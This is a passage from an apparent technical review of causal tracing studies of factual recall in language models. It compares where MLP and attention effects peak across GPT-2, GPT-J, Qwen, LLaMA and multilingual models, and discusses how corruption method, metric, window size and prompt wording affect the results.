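Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP outputs together because single ones had negligible effects. If the layers acted independently, the effect of a window would equal the sum of the effects of its layers. Zhang and Nanda tested this by restoring each MLP output at the last subject token separately, adding up the effects of adjacent layers, and comparing the highest sum in the middle layers with the highest effect of a window:

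$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\max_l \; \mathrm{IE}(\text{window around } l)}{\max_l \; \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{window}} \mathrm{IE}(k)}$$

For most combinations of corruption, metric and window size, restoring the layers in a window together gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring them separately. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the ratio of the joint peak to the summed peak was 1.40 for windows of three layers, 1.75 for five and 1.59 for ten.

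These ratios also mean that the separate effects add up to 57% to 71% of the window's peak, so the window amplifies a weak pattern that already exists in the single layers. If the ratio of 1.59 also applied to the 6.6 points that Meng and colleagues measured for their best ten-layer window, the ten separate effects would add up to about 4.2 points. That is about 0.4 points per layer, which is small enough to look negligible in a plot of single layers.

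For two layers A and B, the extra effect is an interaction term:

$$\mathrm{IE}(A,B) = \mathrm{IE}(A) + \mathrm{IE}(B) + \mathrm{interaction}(A,B)$$

Zhang and Nanda offer two explanations for the advantage of windows, and this interaction term means something different under each. If windows help by blocking corrupted information, the term reflects the removal of damage rather than information that the layers supply. If the layers jointly compute something that none of them can compute alone, the interaction is a real part of recall, and single-layer traces understate the role of the MLPs. Joint computation would fit Hochman and colleagues' finding that newer models usually need several layers to recall a fact.

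One could separate the explanations by restoring one layer and setting its neighbours to neutral values, such as their averages over many prompts. That would block the corrupted information without supplying clean information. If most of the extra effect remained, blocking would be the better explanation.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that when researchers use activation patching on several components at once, the result includes interactions between every pair and every larger group, which one can't predict from separate measurements. They also prove that the interaction between one component and the rest of the model has a bound that grows with the distance between the clean and corrupted activations and with how nonlinear the later layers are.

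This is a reason to be more careful with noise, which moves the embeddings further than replacement does. But the bound is only an upper limit, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran their experiments on attention heads in tasks other than factual recall. Nobody has shown that interactions explain the higher peak under noise.

Without windows, the evidence for the middle layers is weak. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP at a time in GPT-2 XL, they found a weak peak or none, whichever corruption and metric they used. Sen Sharma and colleagues report that restoring just one layer of Pythia-2.8b "barely shows visible patterns". Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only when the effects are small.

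If many layers each contribute a little, single-layer effects should be small. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that many layers do contribute this way, based on a trace of one prompt about Seattle in Pythia-12B. Within each of two groups of layers, the probability of "Seattle" rose and fell without a clear trend. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a single prompt.

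### Settings in later studies

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement whenever suitable pairs exist, and logit difference as the metric. Later studies only partly follow this advice. Sen Sharma and colleagues used token replacement but kept probability as the metric. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) combines noise with logit difference and restores outputs at the end of the prompt, so it doesn't test the early site. Park and Jo kept noise, probability and ten-layer windows for their diffusion models because the effect of a single layer was again too small.

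No study published by late 2026 appears to have repeated the full factual comparison, with both corruptions and both metrics, on a newer model. The evidence that noise exaggerates the MLP peak in factual recall therefore still comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 Large. When two recent models have different traces, some of the difference may come from the corruption, metric or window used.

Noise can also hide an effect. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) applied standard tracing to questions about images, adding noise to the image tokens and part of the text. It found no states that restored the answer, even with windows of ten layers. With a modified method, it found strong effects in the early MLPs while restoring only one layer at a time.

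Diffusion language models learn by filling in masked words, so masked tokens are normal inputs for them. Researchers can therefore corrupt the subject by masking it, instead of adding noise or substituting another name. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) did this with LLaDA-8B and found that MLPs still accounted for most of the early peak.

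## How the trace changes with the prompt and the kind of prediction

The original traces used short sentences that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. If the two sites are characteristic of recalling a fact, they should appear when a model recalls one but not when it predicts the next word in some other way. Researchers have tested this by separating recall from guessing, tracing predictions of grammar instead of facts, and changing the rest of the prompt.

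### Recall, heuristics and guesses

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where the author was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova and colleagues sorted predictions into four kinds and traced each kind separately. They used three tests:

- **Is it a fact?** A place name after "was born in" counts as completing a fact, but "the" does not.
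- **Is the model confident?** The prediction has to be among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt.
- **Could a surface cue explain it?** To look for a cue in the name, they gave the model the text "[X] is a common name in the following country:" and checked its ten likeliest continuations for the answer. To look for a cue in the wording, they replaced the subject with a generic word such as "he" or "it" and checked again. They also looked for answers that overlap with the subject's name.

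These filters miss some cues, so Saynova and colleagues also controlled for what the model could have memorised. They took fewer than 1,000 Wikipedia page views as a sign that the model probably knew little about a subject. For the heuristic prompts, they used invented names, so the model had no facts about them to memorise.

| Kind of prediction | Example from GPT-2 XL | How they chose the prompts | Where restoring MLP outputs mattered most |
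|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore | Confident and correct, well-known subject, no cue found | Last subject token, middle layers |
| Heuristic | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": Ukraine | Confident, invented subject, one kind of cue | No decisive position |
| Guess | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia (the answer is Berlin) | Little-known subject, prediction appears for only one paraphrase | Last prompt token, upper layers |
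| Generic text | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the | Start of a Wikipedia sentence whose next word is not a name or number | Last prompt token, upper layers |

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts of each kind in GPT-2 XL with the original settings, but divided each effect by the total effect. Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. This supports the original interpretation, since the peak appears for prompts whose facts the model has probably memorised. The MLP effect at the end of the prompt was much smaller for exact recall than for guesses and generic text. They suggest that a large effect there may indicate a lack of exact recall.

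The comparison with generic text is limited evidence about the role of the MLPs. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the prediction's probability by only 7% for generic text, compared with about 40% for guesses and 80% for exact recall. If the next word hardly depends on the subject, restoring activations at the subject should have little effect, whatever the MLPs normally do.

Confidence may also explain part of the difference. The model tended to give exact-recall answers higher probabilities, and the main traces used the highest-probability prompts of each kind. When Saynova and colleagues instead traced a mixture of the lowest-probability prompts, the effects at the last prompt token were larger. Park and Jo also note that localization tends to be sharper for facts a model predicts confidently. Dividing by the total effect doesn't remove differences in how a model handles confident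 and uncertain predictions.

The exact-recall sample is also narrow. Its 1,322 prompts for GPT-2 XL paraphrase only 191 facts across seven relations, such as place of birth and country of origin.

### What the average over CounterFact contains

Saynova and colleagues then averaged over a mixture of 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 heuristic prompts and 330 guesses. The average showed the usual peak at the last subject token, even though 67% of the prompts came from groups that did not show it clearly on their own. The peak was stronger in raw probabilities than in fractions of the total effect, as expected if high-confidence exact-recall predictions dominate the average. An average can therefore show an early site even when most of the predictions in the sample are not recall.

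To see whether the original sample might be such a mixture, they examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL is known to complete correctly. (Meng and colleagues report averages over 1,000 facts, so the proportions in their traces may differ a little.)

| Group | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A cue in the name or wording could explain the answer | 510 | 42% |
| No cue found, but fewer than 1,000 page views | 193 (calculated) | 16% |
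| No cue found and more than 1,000 page views | 478 | 40% |
| Missing from the page-view breakdown | 28 (calculated) | 2% |

Only about 40% of the prompts pass both checks for exact recall, and these may still include lucky guesses. Saynova and colleagues could not test the model's confidence on this sample because it has only one wording per fact.

The 42% with a possible cue, however, probably includes some real recall. A model that knows Astrid Lindgren was Swedish might well continue "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:" with "Sweden", and the filter would flag her name as a cue. It flagged 175 of the 205 prompts it could be applied to. The table therefore shows how many answers have an alternative explanation, not how many the model reached by a shortcut. Saynova and colleagues say that their mixture experiment doesn't prove the original result came from a mixture.

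Some of the 1,209 prompts clearly reveal the answer. GPT-2 XL had extended the templates, and it sometimes wrote most of the answer. One prompt says that someone "professionally plays the sport of ice", which leaves only "hockey", and another puts someone's expertise "in the field of quantum", which leaves "physics". Adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely in 22 prompts and lowered its probability by less than 40% in another 37. Eight prompts contain the word "not". One of them ends by saying that Louis Bonaparte's language is "not the language of the", and GPT-2 XL completes it with "French", which is the correct object but makes the sentence contradict the fact.

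There are too few of these prompts to have produced the early site, but tracing a single prompt like this would give almost no evidence about recall.

### Traces of grammar

Tracing a prediction that needs no facts is another way to test whether the pattern is specific to facts. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu et al., 2024) does this for grammatical agreement, using GPT-2 XL and the original settings. The sentences come from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature. After "Tracy praises those lucky", for example, the model should prefer "guys" to "guy". Here the noise goes on "those", which determines the right form.

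The division between early MLPs and late attention seen for facts did not appear for determiner-noun agreement. For subject-verb agreement, the order was reversed, with attention peaking at about layer 25 and the MLP effect strongest in layers 30 to 35.

Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the division of labour is unstable. But the absence of an early site for grammar would also be expected if the early site reflects a lookup. The choice of "are" after "the authors" depends on the noun being plural, not on who the authors were. On this reading, the grammar traces support a link between the early site and facts, as the generic sentences do.

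Their factual traces are stronger evidence against a general rule. They report that many of these traces lack a clean split between the sites, though they give no count. In their example, a trace published by Meng and colleagues, MLP outputs matter at both the subject and the end of the prompt. Niu and colleagues did reproduce the split in the average over many facts, but MLPs also had a weaker effect at the late site. Guesses in the sample may be one source of that effect, since guesses produced a late MLP effect in Saynova and colleagues' traces.

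Niu and colleagues also applied the "knowledge neuron" method of Dai and colleagues to grammar. In BERT, it identified one neuron for the plural determiners "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural determiners and also of "scattered", which is not a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. These interventions reversed BERT's choice between the correct and incorrect form in at most 5.2% of cases. Finding a few influential MLP neurons for an answer isn't, by itself, evidence that they store a fact, because the same method finds such neurons for grammatical number, and those seem to track which words usually occur together.

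### Rewording the same fact

The peak can also move when only the wording changes. The evidence in *KnowledgeDebugger*, a July 2026 study, comes from GPT-2 XL and a handful of hand-picked prompts. It gives results for three wordings about each of two landmarks:

| Prompt | Layer of the peak |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
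| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the clean hidden states at those words are identical. The difference between layers 16 and 20 must therefore come from how the later words use those states, or from the random noise if the draws differed. It can't mean that the model recalled the tower's location in different layers at that position. The peak layer depends partly on the rest of the prompt, so it can't be taken as the layer where the fact is stored.

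Some of the variation is also too small for the method to resolve. If these traces used the original ten-layer windows, the windows centred on layers 16 and 20 share six layers, although those centred on 12 and 20 share only two. *KnowledgeDebugger* reports that results tended to converge on a similar region of the model. Six prompts are enough to show that wording matters, but too few to estimate how much it matters in general. Peaks also differ between facts, as Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J.

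The Space Needle prompts, a standard example, also contain a cue. "Seattle" was among the hidden state's ten most favoured words by layer 3 in the first prompt and layer 2 in the second, long before the trace peaks. It did not appear that early when "downtown" was no longer the last word. The study attributes this to a simple association between "downtown" and "Seattle". GPT-2 XL still needs the landmark's name to answer with confidence, as Arora's replication showed.

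The trace also changes with the length of the subject's name. When Choe and colleagues traced 100 prompts with single-token subjects, the effect at the first relation token after the subject increased in every model they tested.

### Corrupting the relation

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied the part of recall that standard tracing misses by adding noise to the relation tokens instead of the subject tokens. They then restored MLP and attention outputs as before. They used 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and also tested GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

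Both kinds of output had their strongest effects at the last relation token, which in these prompts is also the last token of the prompt. The MLP effects extended from the early layers to the middle and upper-middle ones. Averaged over all layers, in percentage points of probability, the effects were:

| Restored position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last subject token | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
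| First relation token | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Last relation token | 2.23 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

These are averages over layers, so they are not comparable with the peak effects in standard traces. The Llama-2 effect is largest at the same position, but it is very small in absolute terms.

The near-zero effect at the subject follows mostly from the architecture. Noise on later words doesn't change the hidden states at the subject, so restoring those states has no effect. Restoration can have an effect there only if part of the relation comes before the subject, as in "The mother tongue of". The result is therefore not evidence that the subject matters less than the relation.

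Unlike in a standard trace, the last prompt token now receives noise itself, so restoring an early MLP output there may simply help the model identify the damaged word "of" or "in". To find out what the later layers add, Liu and colleagues adapted the attributes rate to this position. They measured the share of the hidden state's top 50 words that appeared in a list of 200 plausible answers for the relation. This share rose until about layer 36 of GPT-2 XL and then levelled off. For "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the top words at layer 35 included "English", "Arabic", "Sanskrit" and "Hindi". Disabling MLPs at this position lowered the share much more than disabling attention did.

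MLPs also contribute at the end of the prompt, where they seem to promote answers of the right type. Standard traces don't show much of this contribution because the corrupted run keeps the relation, which still indicates the type of answer, such as a language. This is partly why the effect at the end of the prompt appears to come mainly from attention in those traces.

### Facts that depend on a date

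The correct completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" depends on the year. It is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied how a year in the prompt changes the answer. Each prompt had the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and came after five completed examples about other facts. The study tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It kept only facts for which a model gave correct, different answers for at least two years.

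Blocking attention from the subject tokens to the year harmed the prediction when done in the early to middle layers, and blocking attention from the last prompt token to the year harmed it from the middle layers onwards. The year therefore affects the answer both through the subject tokens and directly at the final position.

To examine the first route, Niwa and colleagues copied the hidden state at the last subject token from the prompt for one year into the prompt for another, for instance Ronaldo's 2010 state into the 2020 prompt. This raised the score of the answer for the copied state's year, lowered the score of the answer for the prompt's year, and barely changed the scores of answers for other years. The effect peaked in the middle layers.

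The copied state might have carried only the year, with later layers looking up the team. To test this, Niwa and colleagues estimated the average shift that a change of year causes in the hidden states of other subjects, and added that shift instead of copying the state. At the layer where the two interventions differed most, copying the subject's own state recovered 24% to 38% of the logit difference, depending on the model, while adding the average shift recovered at most 10%. So the change is mostly specific to the subject, which fits the idea that the model resolves part of the answer at the subject's name.

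This is good evidence for the early site's position in newer models, and it involves no noise. It doesn't confirm the role of MLPs there, because Niwa and colleagues copied whole hidden states.

To test the direct route, they isolated what attention had brought from the year to the last prompt token and added the difference between the two years at every layer. When the MLPs at that token could respond to this change, those MLPs accounted for a recovery of 37% to 49% of the logit difference. When the MLPs were frozen, the recovery was at most 1%. Attention brings the year to the last token, but MLPs in the upper layers are needed to turn it into a preference for one answer. This is a second case in which MLPs at the end of the prompt do more than in the original two-site account.

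The routes work largely in parallel. In three models, the gains from allowing each route alone added up to within 5% of the gain from allowing both. In the DeepSeek model, the sum was 7% lower than the gain from allowing both. Among prompts that benefited from at least one route, 73% to 82% benefited from each route alone. The subject route's share of the combined gain varied by relation, from 64% to 75% for political and other positions held to 20% to 46% for sports teams.

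The subject route exists only because the year comes before the name. Niwa and colleagues tested only one prompt format, in English, so the balance they measured may not hold for other ways of giving a date.

Questions that ask a model directly for the current year or date have no subject to look up. For these questions, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found no layer or token position that mattered consistently across types of prompt.

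A prompt can also contain the answer, so the model doesn't need to recall it. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied ATLAS, a model that retrieves text before it answers. When the text contradicted a fact the model had memorised, ATLAS relied more on the text. Given a passage in which Milan was the capital of Sweden, it answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95. CounterFact's one-sentence templates normally contain no answer to copy, so traces based on them don't cover this common way of answering a question.

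### A tendency rather than a rule

To measure how well the kind of prediction can be identified from a trace, Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network on the effects at the first and last subject tokens and the last prompt token. For GPT-2 XL, the network classified 73% of 1,000 new prompts correctly, compared with 25% expected by chance. It identified 180 of the 250 cases of exact recall and mistook most of the other 70 for heuristic predictions. It also wrongly labelled 45 other prompts as exact recall. The network may be less accurate on ordinary prompts, because the heuristic examples all used invented names, which could themselves affect the traces.

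The early site therefore gives some information about recall but isn't a reliable sign of it. The best-supported claim is that, for well-known facts in short sentences that begin with the subject, restoring middle-layer MLP outputs at the last subject token has a large effect on average. This result becomes clearer when researchers remove likely guesses, which supports it, but it doesn't predict the trace of any given prompt. A missing early site could mean that the model guessed, that an earlier part of the name was enough, or that the wording supplied the answer. Replacing the subject with "he" or "it" is an easy first check, because a prompt that still produces the same answer is a poor test of recall.

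## Replications in other transformer families and sizes

The original evidence came from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers have since traced other transformers with 0.1 to 20 billion parameters. Nearly all have an early site at the subject's name, and MLPs usually account for most of its effect. The main exception is the Qwen family, where attention in the first few layers has an unusually large effect.

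### Other GPT models in 2022

Meng and colleagues traced four more models: GPT-2 Medium (24 layers), GPT-2 Large (36 layers), and two models from the research group EleutherAI, GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters, 44 layers). For GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, they reused the GPT-2 XL prompts and dropped those for which the larger model predicted a different object. They therefore tested the models on nearly the same facts, which is rare in this literature. But GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, already predicted all of these facts correctly, so the traces don't show how GPT-NeoX recalls facts that only larger models learn.

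In all four models, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token had a large effect, though the peak layer differed. Attention again dominated at the end of the prompt in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

In GPT-NeoX, restoring the hidden states of tokens before the last subject token made the correct answer less likely, whereas it had little effect in the smaller models. This may be because a partly restored name points the model towards a different subject that begins with the same word. Attention modules with strong effects also appeared at lower layers in GPT-NeoX.

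Attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues suggested that the attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts, or that the models may have too few layers to spread out the reading of the subject's name, so attention has to do it in one or two layers.

The second explanation is plausible for GPT-J, but GPT-NeoX has only four fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, which seems too small a difference to make it process names so much faster. If depth were the cause, GPT-2 Medium should show the effect more strongly than either EleutherAI model, because it has fewer layers than both.

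The EleutherAI models also differ from GPT-2 in running attention and the MLP in parallel. In GPT-2, attention in the lowest layer can bring information from "Space" and "Need" to "le" before the MLP in that layer runs. In GPT-J, that MLP receives only "le", and information from the rest of the name can reach the MLPs at "le" only from the next layer on. This might make early attention more important, but the 2022 comparison can't separate this effect from those of other differences between the models.

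### Seventeen models from four families

In September 2025, Choe and colleagues carried out the broadest replication, testing five GPT, three LLaMA, five Qwen and four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. The distilled models are Qwen or LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Three of the four started from Qwen, so eight of the 17 models are Qwen models or derived from them.

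The sample was 100 CounterFact facts that the model predicted correctly, a tenth of the original number, so small effects are hard to measure. Suppose, for example, that the effect of restoring a module varied between facts with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average would be about 0.6 points with 1,000 facts but 2 points with 100, which is larger than the 1.6-point attention effect at the last subject token in the original GPT-2 XL traces.

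When Choe and colleagues restored activations at the last subject token, the GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the familiar pattern of large effects from MLPs in the lower layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the distilled model based on it, attention in the earliest layers had notably large effects. The researchers mainly conclude that Qwen models recall facts more through early attention than through MLPs. In an appendix covering the whole Qwen family, they more moderately describe both kinds of module as contributing in the early layers.

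The distilled models resembled the models they started from. Those based on Qwen showed effects from both attention and MLPs, while the one based on LLaMA showed no clear attention effect at the last subject token. DeepSeek's further training evidently didn't remove the difference between the families, so that difference probably comes from their architecture or original training.

### Severing gives a different answer

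Choe and colleagues then used severing, which restores a hidden state while holding one kind of module at its corrupted outputs. If early attention does most of the recall in Qwen, severing it should remove most of the effect of restoring the state.

To choose which layers to sever, they measured how unevenly each module's effect was spread over the layers. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

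$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2L \sum_i x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised average indirect effect at layer $i$ and $L$ is the number of layers. The coefficient is zero when every layer has the same effect and approaches one when a single layer of a deep network has the entire effect. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its distilled version, the attention effect was highly concentrated in the fourth layer. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the effects of both modules were more evenly spread.

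Choe and colleagues took this concentration as further evidence that attention has a key role in Qwen, but the Gini coefficient doesn't measure how much a module matters. Suppose attention has effects of 4, 0, 0 and 0 points in a four-layer model, and the MLPs have effects of 3 points in every layer. The coefficient is 0.75 for attention and zero for the MLPs, even though the MLPs' total effect is three times as large.

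They then severed the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated and measured how far the average indirect effect fell:

| Model | Fall when they severed MLPs | Fall when they severed attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

By this measure, Qwen and LLaMA are almost identical. In both models, severing MLPs removes most of the effect, while severing attention barely changes it. GPT-2 XL, the original example of recall through MLPs, depends the most on attention.

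Choe and colleagues concluded that severing fails to suppress attention properly. They argue that information can take other routes when one attention layer is blocked, but not when an MLP is blocked, because an MLP processes each token separately. But this should be true of any transformer, and severing attention removed 31% of the effect in GPT-2 XL. Alternative routes may contribute to the result, but they don't explain why severing attention reduced the effect so much less in Qwen.

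### Knockout and the role of early attention

For their third measure, Choe and colleagues ran the models on intact prompts and set the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then measured the attributes rate, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues did, but also counted words similar in meaning to those in the Wikipedia passages about the subject.

They judged similarity by comparing word vectors from the language model Sentence-BERT, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since "combat" and "fight" pass at 0.71 while "movie" and "cinema" fail at 0.68.

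In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the rate fell substantially when Choe and colleagues disabled early MLPs. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its distilled version, it also fell substantially when they disabled early attention. They trust this result more than the severing result, and they conclude that Qwen stores a substantial share of its facts in early attention layers.

The three results may not actually conflict. Suppose that early attention gathers the pieces of a name at its last token and that MLPs then use the whole name to recall facts. For the Space Needle, one would expect the following:

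- Restoring early attention outputs at "le" has a large effect, because it brings back information about "Space" and "Need" that the noise had destroyed.
- Severing attention has a small effect once the restored hidden state at "le" already contains the gathered name.
- Knocking out early attention has a large effect, because the MLPs never receive the whole name.

The results of Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues support this reading, since restoring early attention in GPT-J also had a strong effect but severing it did not. Qwen may gather the name in fewer layers, which would explain why its attention effect is so concentrated.

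If this account is right, the knockout doesn't show that attention weights store facts, because a model can't look up a subject it hasn't identified. The severing result also counts against the version of the storage claim in which attention at "le" looks up Seattle from the information at "le" itself, since freezing that attention should then have removed much more of the effect. But severing can't rule out that attention retrieves facts from the earlier words of the name, because those words are still corrupted.

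To test whether the need to combine several tokens could explain the pattern, Choe and colleagues built 100 prompts with single-token subjects. Early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its distilled version than in the GPT models. This is the best evidence that early attention in Qwen does more than assemble names.

The effect of restoring early attention outputs isn't good evidence that attention stores facts, because a token can attend to itself. With a single-token subject, a clean attention output can contain a transformed copy of the subject's own embedding, so restoring it may simply give later layers the subject's identity. A more direct test would restore early attention outputs while freezing the MLPs at the same token. If the effect disappeared, attention would mainly be supplying the MLPs with input.

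Other studies suggest that the contrast between Qwen and other models is less sharp. Park and Jo found that MLPs were the primary early site in both Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, with early attention a secondary site in Qwen. *Too Late to Recall* reports early effects from both MLPs and attention at the subject's tokens in every language model tested, including those underlying its LLaVA systems. Early attention therefore seems to matter in several families, and Qwen is probably an unusually strong case rather than a different kind of model.

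### Exceptions to the family pattern

Three of the 17 models don't fit a simple division by family. In GPT-2 Large, restoring early attention had a significant effect, unlike in the smaller and larger GPT-2 models. Choe and colleagues call it the exception in the GPT family but don't mention GPT-J, where both 2022 papers had found strong early-attention effects.

In **LLaMA-3.2-3B**, restoration showed no clear attention effect at the last subject token, but knocking out early attention clearly lowered the number of related words. Choe and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model recalls facts mainly through early attention. One of the three LLaMA models therefore behaves like Qwen on the knockout measure.

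The knockout results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were inconsistent, and Choe and colleagues left them for future work. In the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, both early attention and early MLPs contributed.

These exceptions matter because the study has few independent cases. All the Qwen models are from one developer and one generation, Qwen 2.5, and the distilled versions start from their weights. The evidence that a model's family determines the pattern therefore comes from three lineages, and two of them, LLaMA and GPT, each contain an exception.

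### Depth does not explain the difference

The 17 models also provide a test of the idea that shallow models need strong early attention. If depth were decisive, models with the same number of layers should look alike. The table sorts some of them by what Choe and colleagues found when they restored activations:

| Layers | Mainly early MLPs | Early attention also prominent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | GPT-2 Small | |
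| 16 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | |
| 24 | GPT-2 Medium | Qwen-2.5-0.5B |
| 28 | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qwen-2.5-7B |
| 36 | | GPT-2 Large, Qwen-2.5-3B |
| 48 | GPT-2 XL | Qwen-2.5-14B |

At each of 24, 28 and 48 layers, at least one model has prominent early attention and at least one doesn't. The two shallowest models don't have it. Choe and colleagues conclude that depth alone doesn't determine how much attention contributes. The comparison is fairly strong evidence against depth as a general explanation, though depth could still matter within a model family.

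In 2022, Meng and colleagues offered two alternative explanations. One was that early attention may store facts, and the other was that limited depth may affect how shallow models read the subject's name. A later study describes this as a single claim that shallow models may store facts in early attention. The new evidence counts against the depth explanation but leaves open whether early attention stores facts.

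Choe and colleagues also compared several other features in seven of the models. None of them separates the models with strong early attention from the rest:

- **Size of the MLP's expanded vector.** It is 8,960 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which lies between 8,192 in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 14,336 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Both LLaMA models rely mainly on MLPs.
- **Number of attention heads.** Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 336 in total and Qwen-2.5-14B has 1,920, the lowest and highest totals in the comparison, yet both have strong early attention.
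- **Type of attention.** Qwen and LLaMA both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computation, but their traces differ.
- **Vocabulary.** LLaMA-3.2-1B's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is much closer in size to Qwen's 151,936 than to GPT-2's 50,257, but its trace looks more like GPT-2's.

This rules out simple explanations based on any one feature, but not explanations based on a combination of features. The families also differ in training data and methods, and comparing finished models can't isolate the effects of these differences. Isolating them would require training otherwise identical models with one feature changed.

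### Multilingual models

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested whether the pattern extends beyond models trained mainly on English. They traced XGLM (7.5 billion parameters), EuroLLM (9 billion) and mT5-xl (3.7 billion), using facts in English and up to ten other languages. They scaled the restoration window to 12% of each model's layers and measured effects on the answer's logit.

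EuroLLM had an early MLP site at the last subject token, and the pattern was similar across languages. In mT5, the site extended through all the encoder layers, and the first subject token mattered almost as much as the last. This makes sense because mT5's encoder lets every token attend to the words on both sides, so the whole name is available at the first subject token as well as the last.

XGLM is the clearest case of a transformer that recalls facts without the usual early MLP site. The site was missing even in English, where the sample contained 1,812 facts, and early attention didn't take its place. The model still used the subject, since blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the later layers lowered the answer's probability. The information may be spread over more tokens or layers than one four-layer window can restore.

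At the end of the prompt, both MLPs and attention had strong effects in all three models, whereas attention had dominated in GPT-2 XL. The metric also affected the comparison. When Fierro and colleagues measured probability instead of logits in EuroLLM, attention at the last subject token appeared more important than MLPs at the last prompt token. Choe and colleagues measured restoration in probability, so part of the early-attention effect they found in Qwen could depend on the metric. Repeating their traces with logits would test this.

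### Comparing layers by relative depth

Researchers often compare positions as fractions of depth, because layer 8 is near the end of a 12-layer model but near the start of a 48-layer one. The table gives the share of the network's layers below each location. Exact figures are available for only a few models, and they come from different measurements.

| Model | Measurement | Layer | Share of layers below it |
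|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | Peak effect of one hidden state | 15 | 31% |
| GPT-2 XL | Centre of the best MLP window | 17 | 35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Severing MLPs stops mattering much | About 18 | 38% |
| GPT-J (28 layers) | Gap from severing MLPs starts to shrink | After 8 | 29% |
| GPT-J | MLP layers selected for editing | 3 to 8 | 11% to 29% |
| GPT-NeoX (44 layers) | MLP layers selected for editing | 6 to 10 | 14% to 23% |
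| Qwen-2.5-1.5B (28 layers) | Most concentrated attention effect | Fourth | About 11% to 14% |

The MLP locations all fall in the lower two fifths of the network. They appear somewhat lower in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL, but the editing ranges are not peaks, so the table doesn't establish a trend with size. The peak also varies widely between prompts within one model. The Eiffel Tower prompts in *KnowledgeDebugger* peaked anywhere from 25% to 42% of the way up GPT-2 XL, a larger difference than the one between the severing results for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

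Window size also limits the comparison. A ten-layer window covers 21% of the layers in GPT-2 XL, 36% in GPT-J and 83% in GPT-2 Small, so a peak in GPT-2 Small would give almost no information about location. Scaling the window to the model, as Fierro and colleagues did, avoids this problem but changes how many outputs researchers restore at once.

Comparing layers by relative depth makes more sense in the middle of a network than at its ends. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* measured how much each layer changes the direction of the hidden state in Pythia models of different depths. The first and last layers made large changes in both shallow and deep models, while the layers in between made small changes that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the model's number of layers.

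This suggests that deeper models divide the work of the middle layers into finer steps, so it is reasonable to compare MLP peaks there by fraction of total depth. For attention in the first few layers, the absolute layer number may be more informative. If the first layers do similar work in models of any depth, a deeper model wouldn't necessarily use more layers to read a name, which is another reason to doubt the 2022 explanation.

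### Why the same region is both "early" and "middle"

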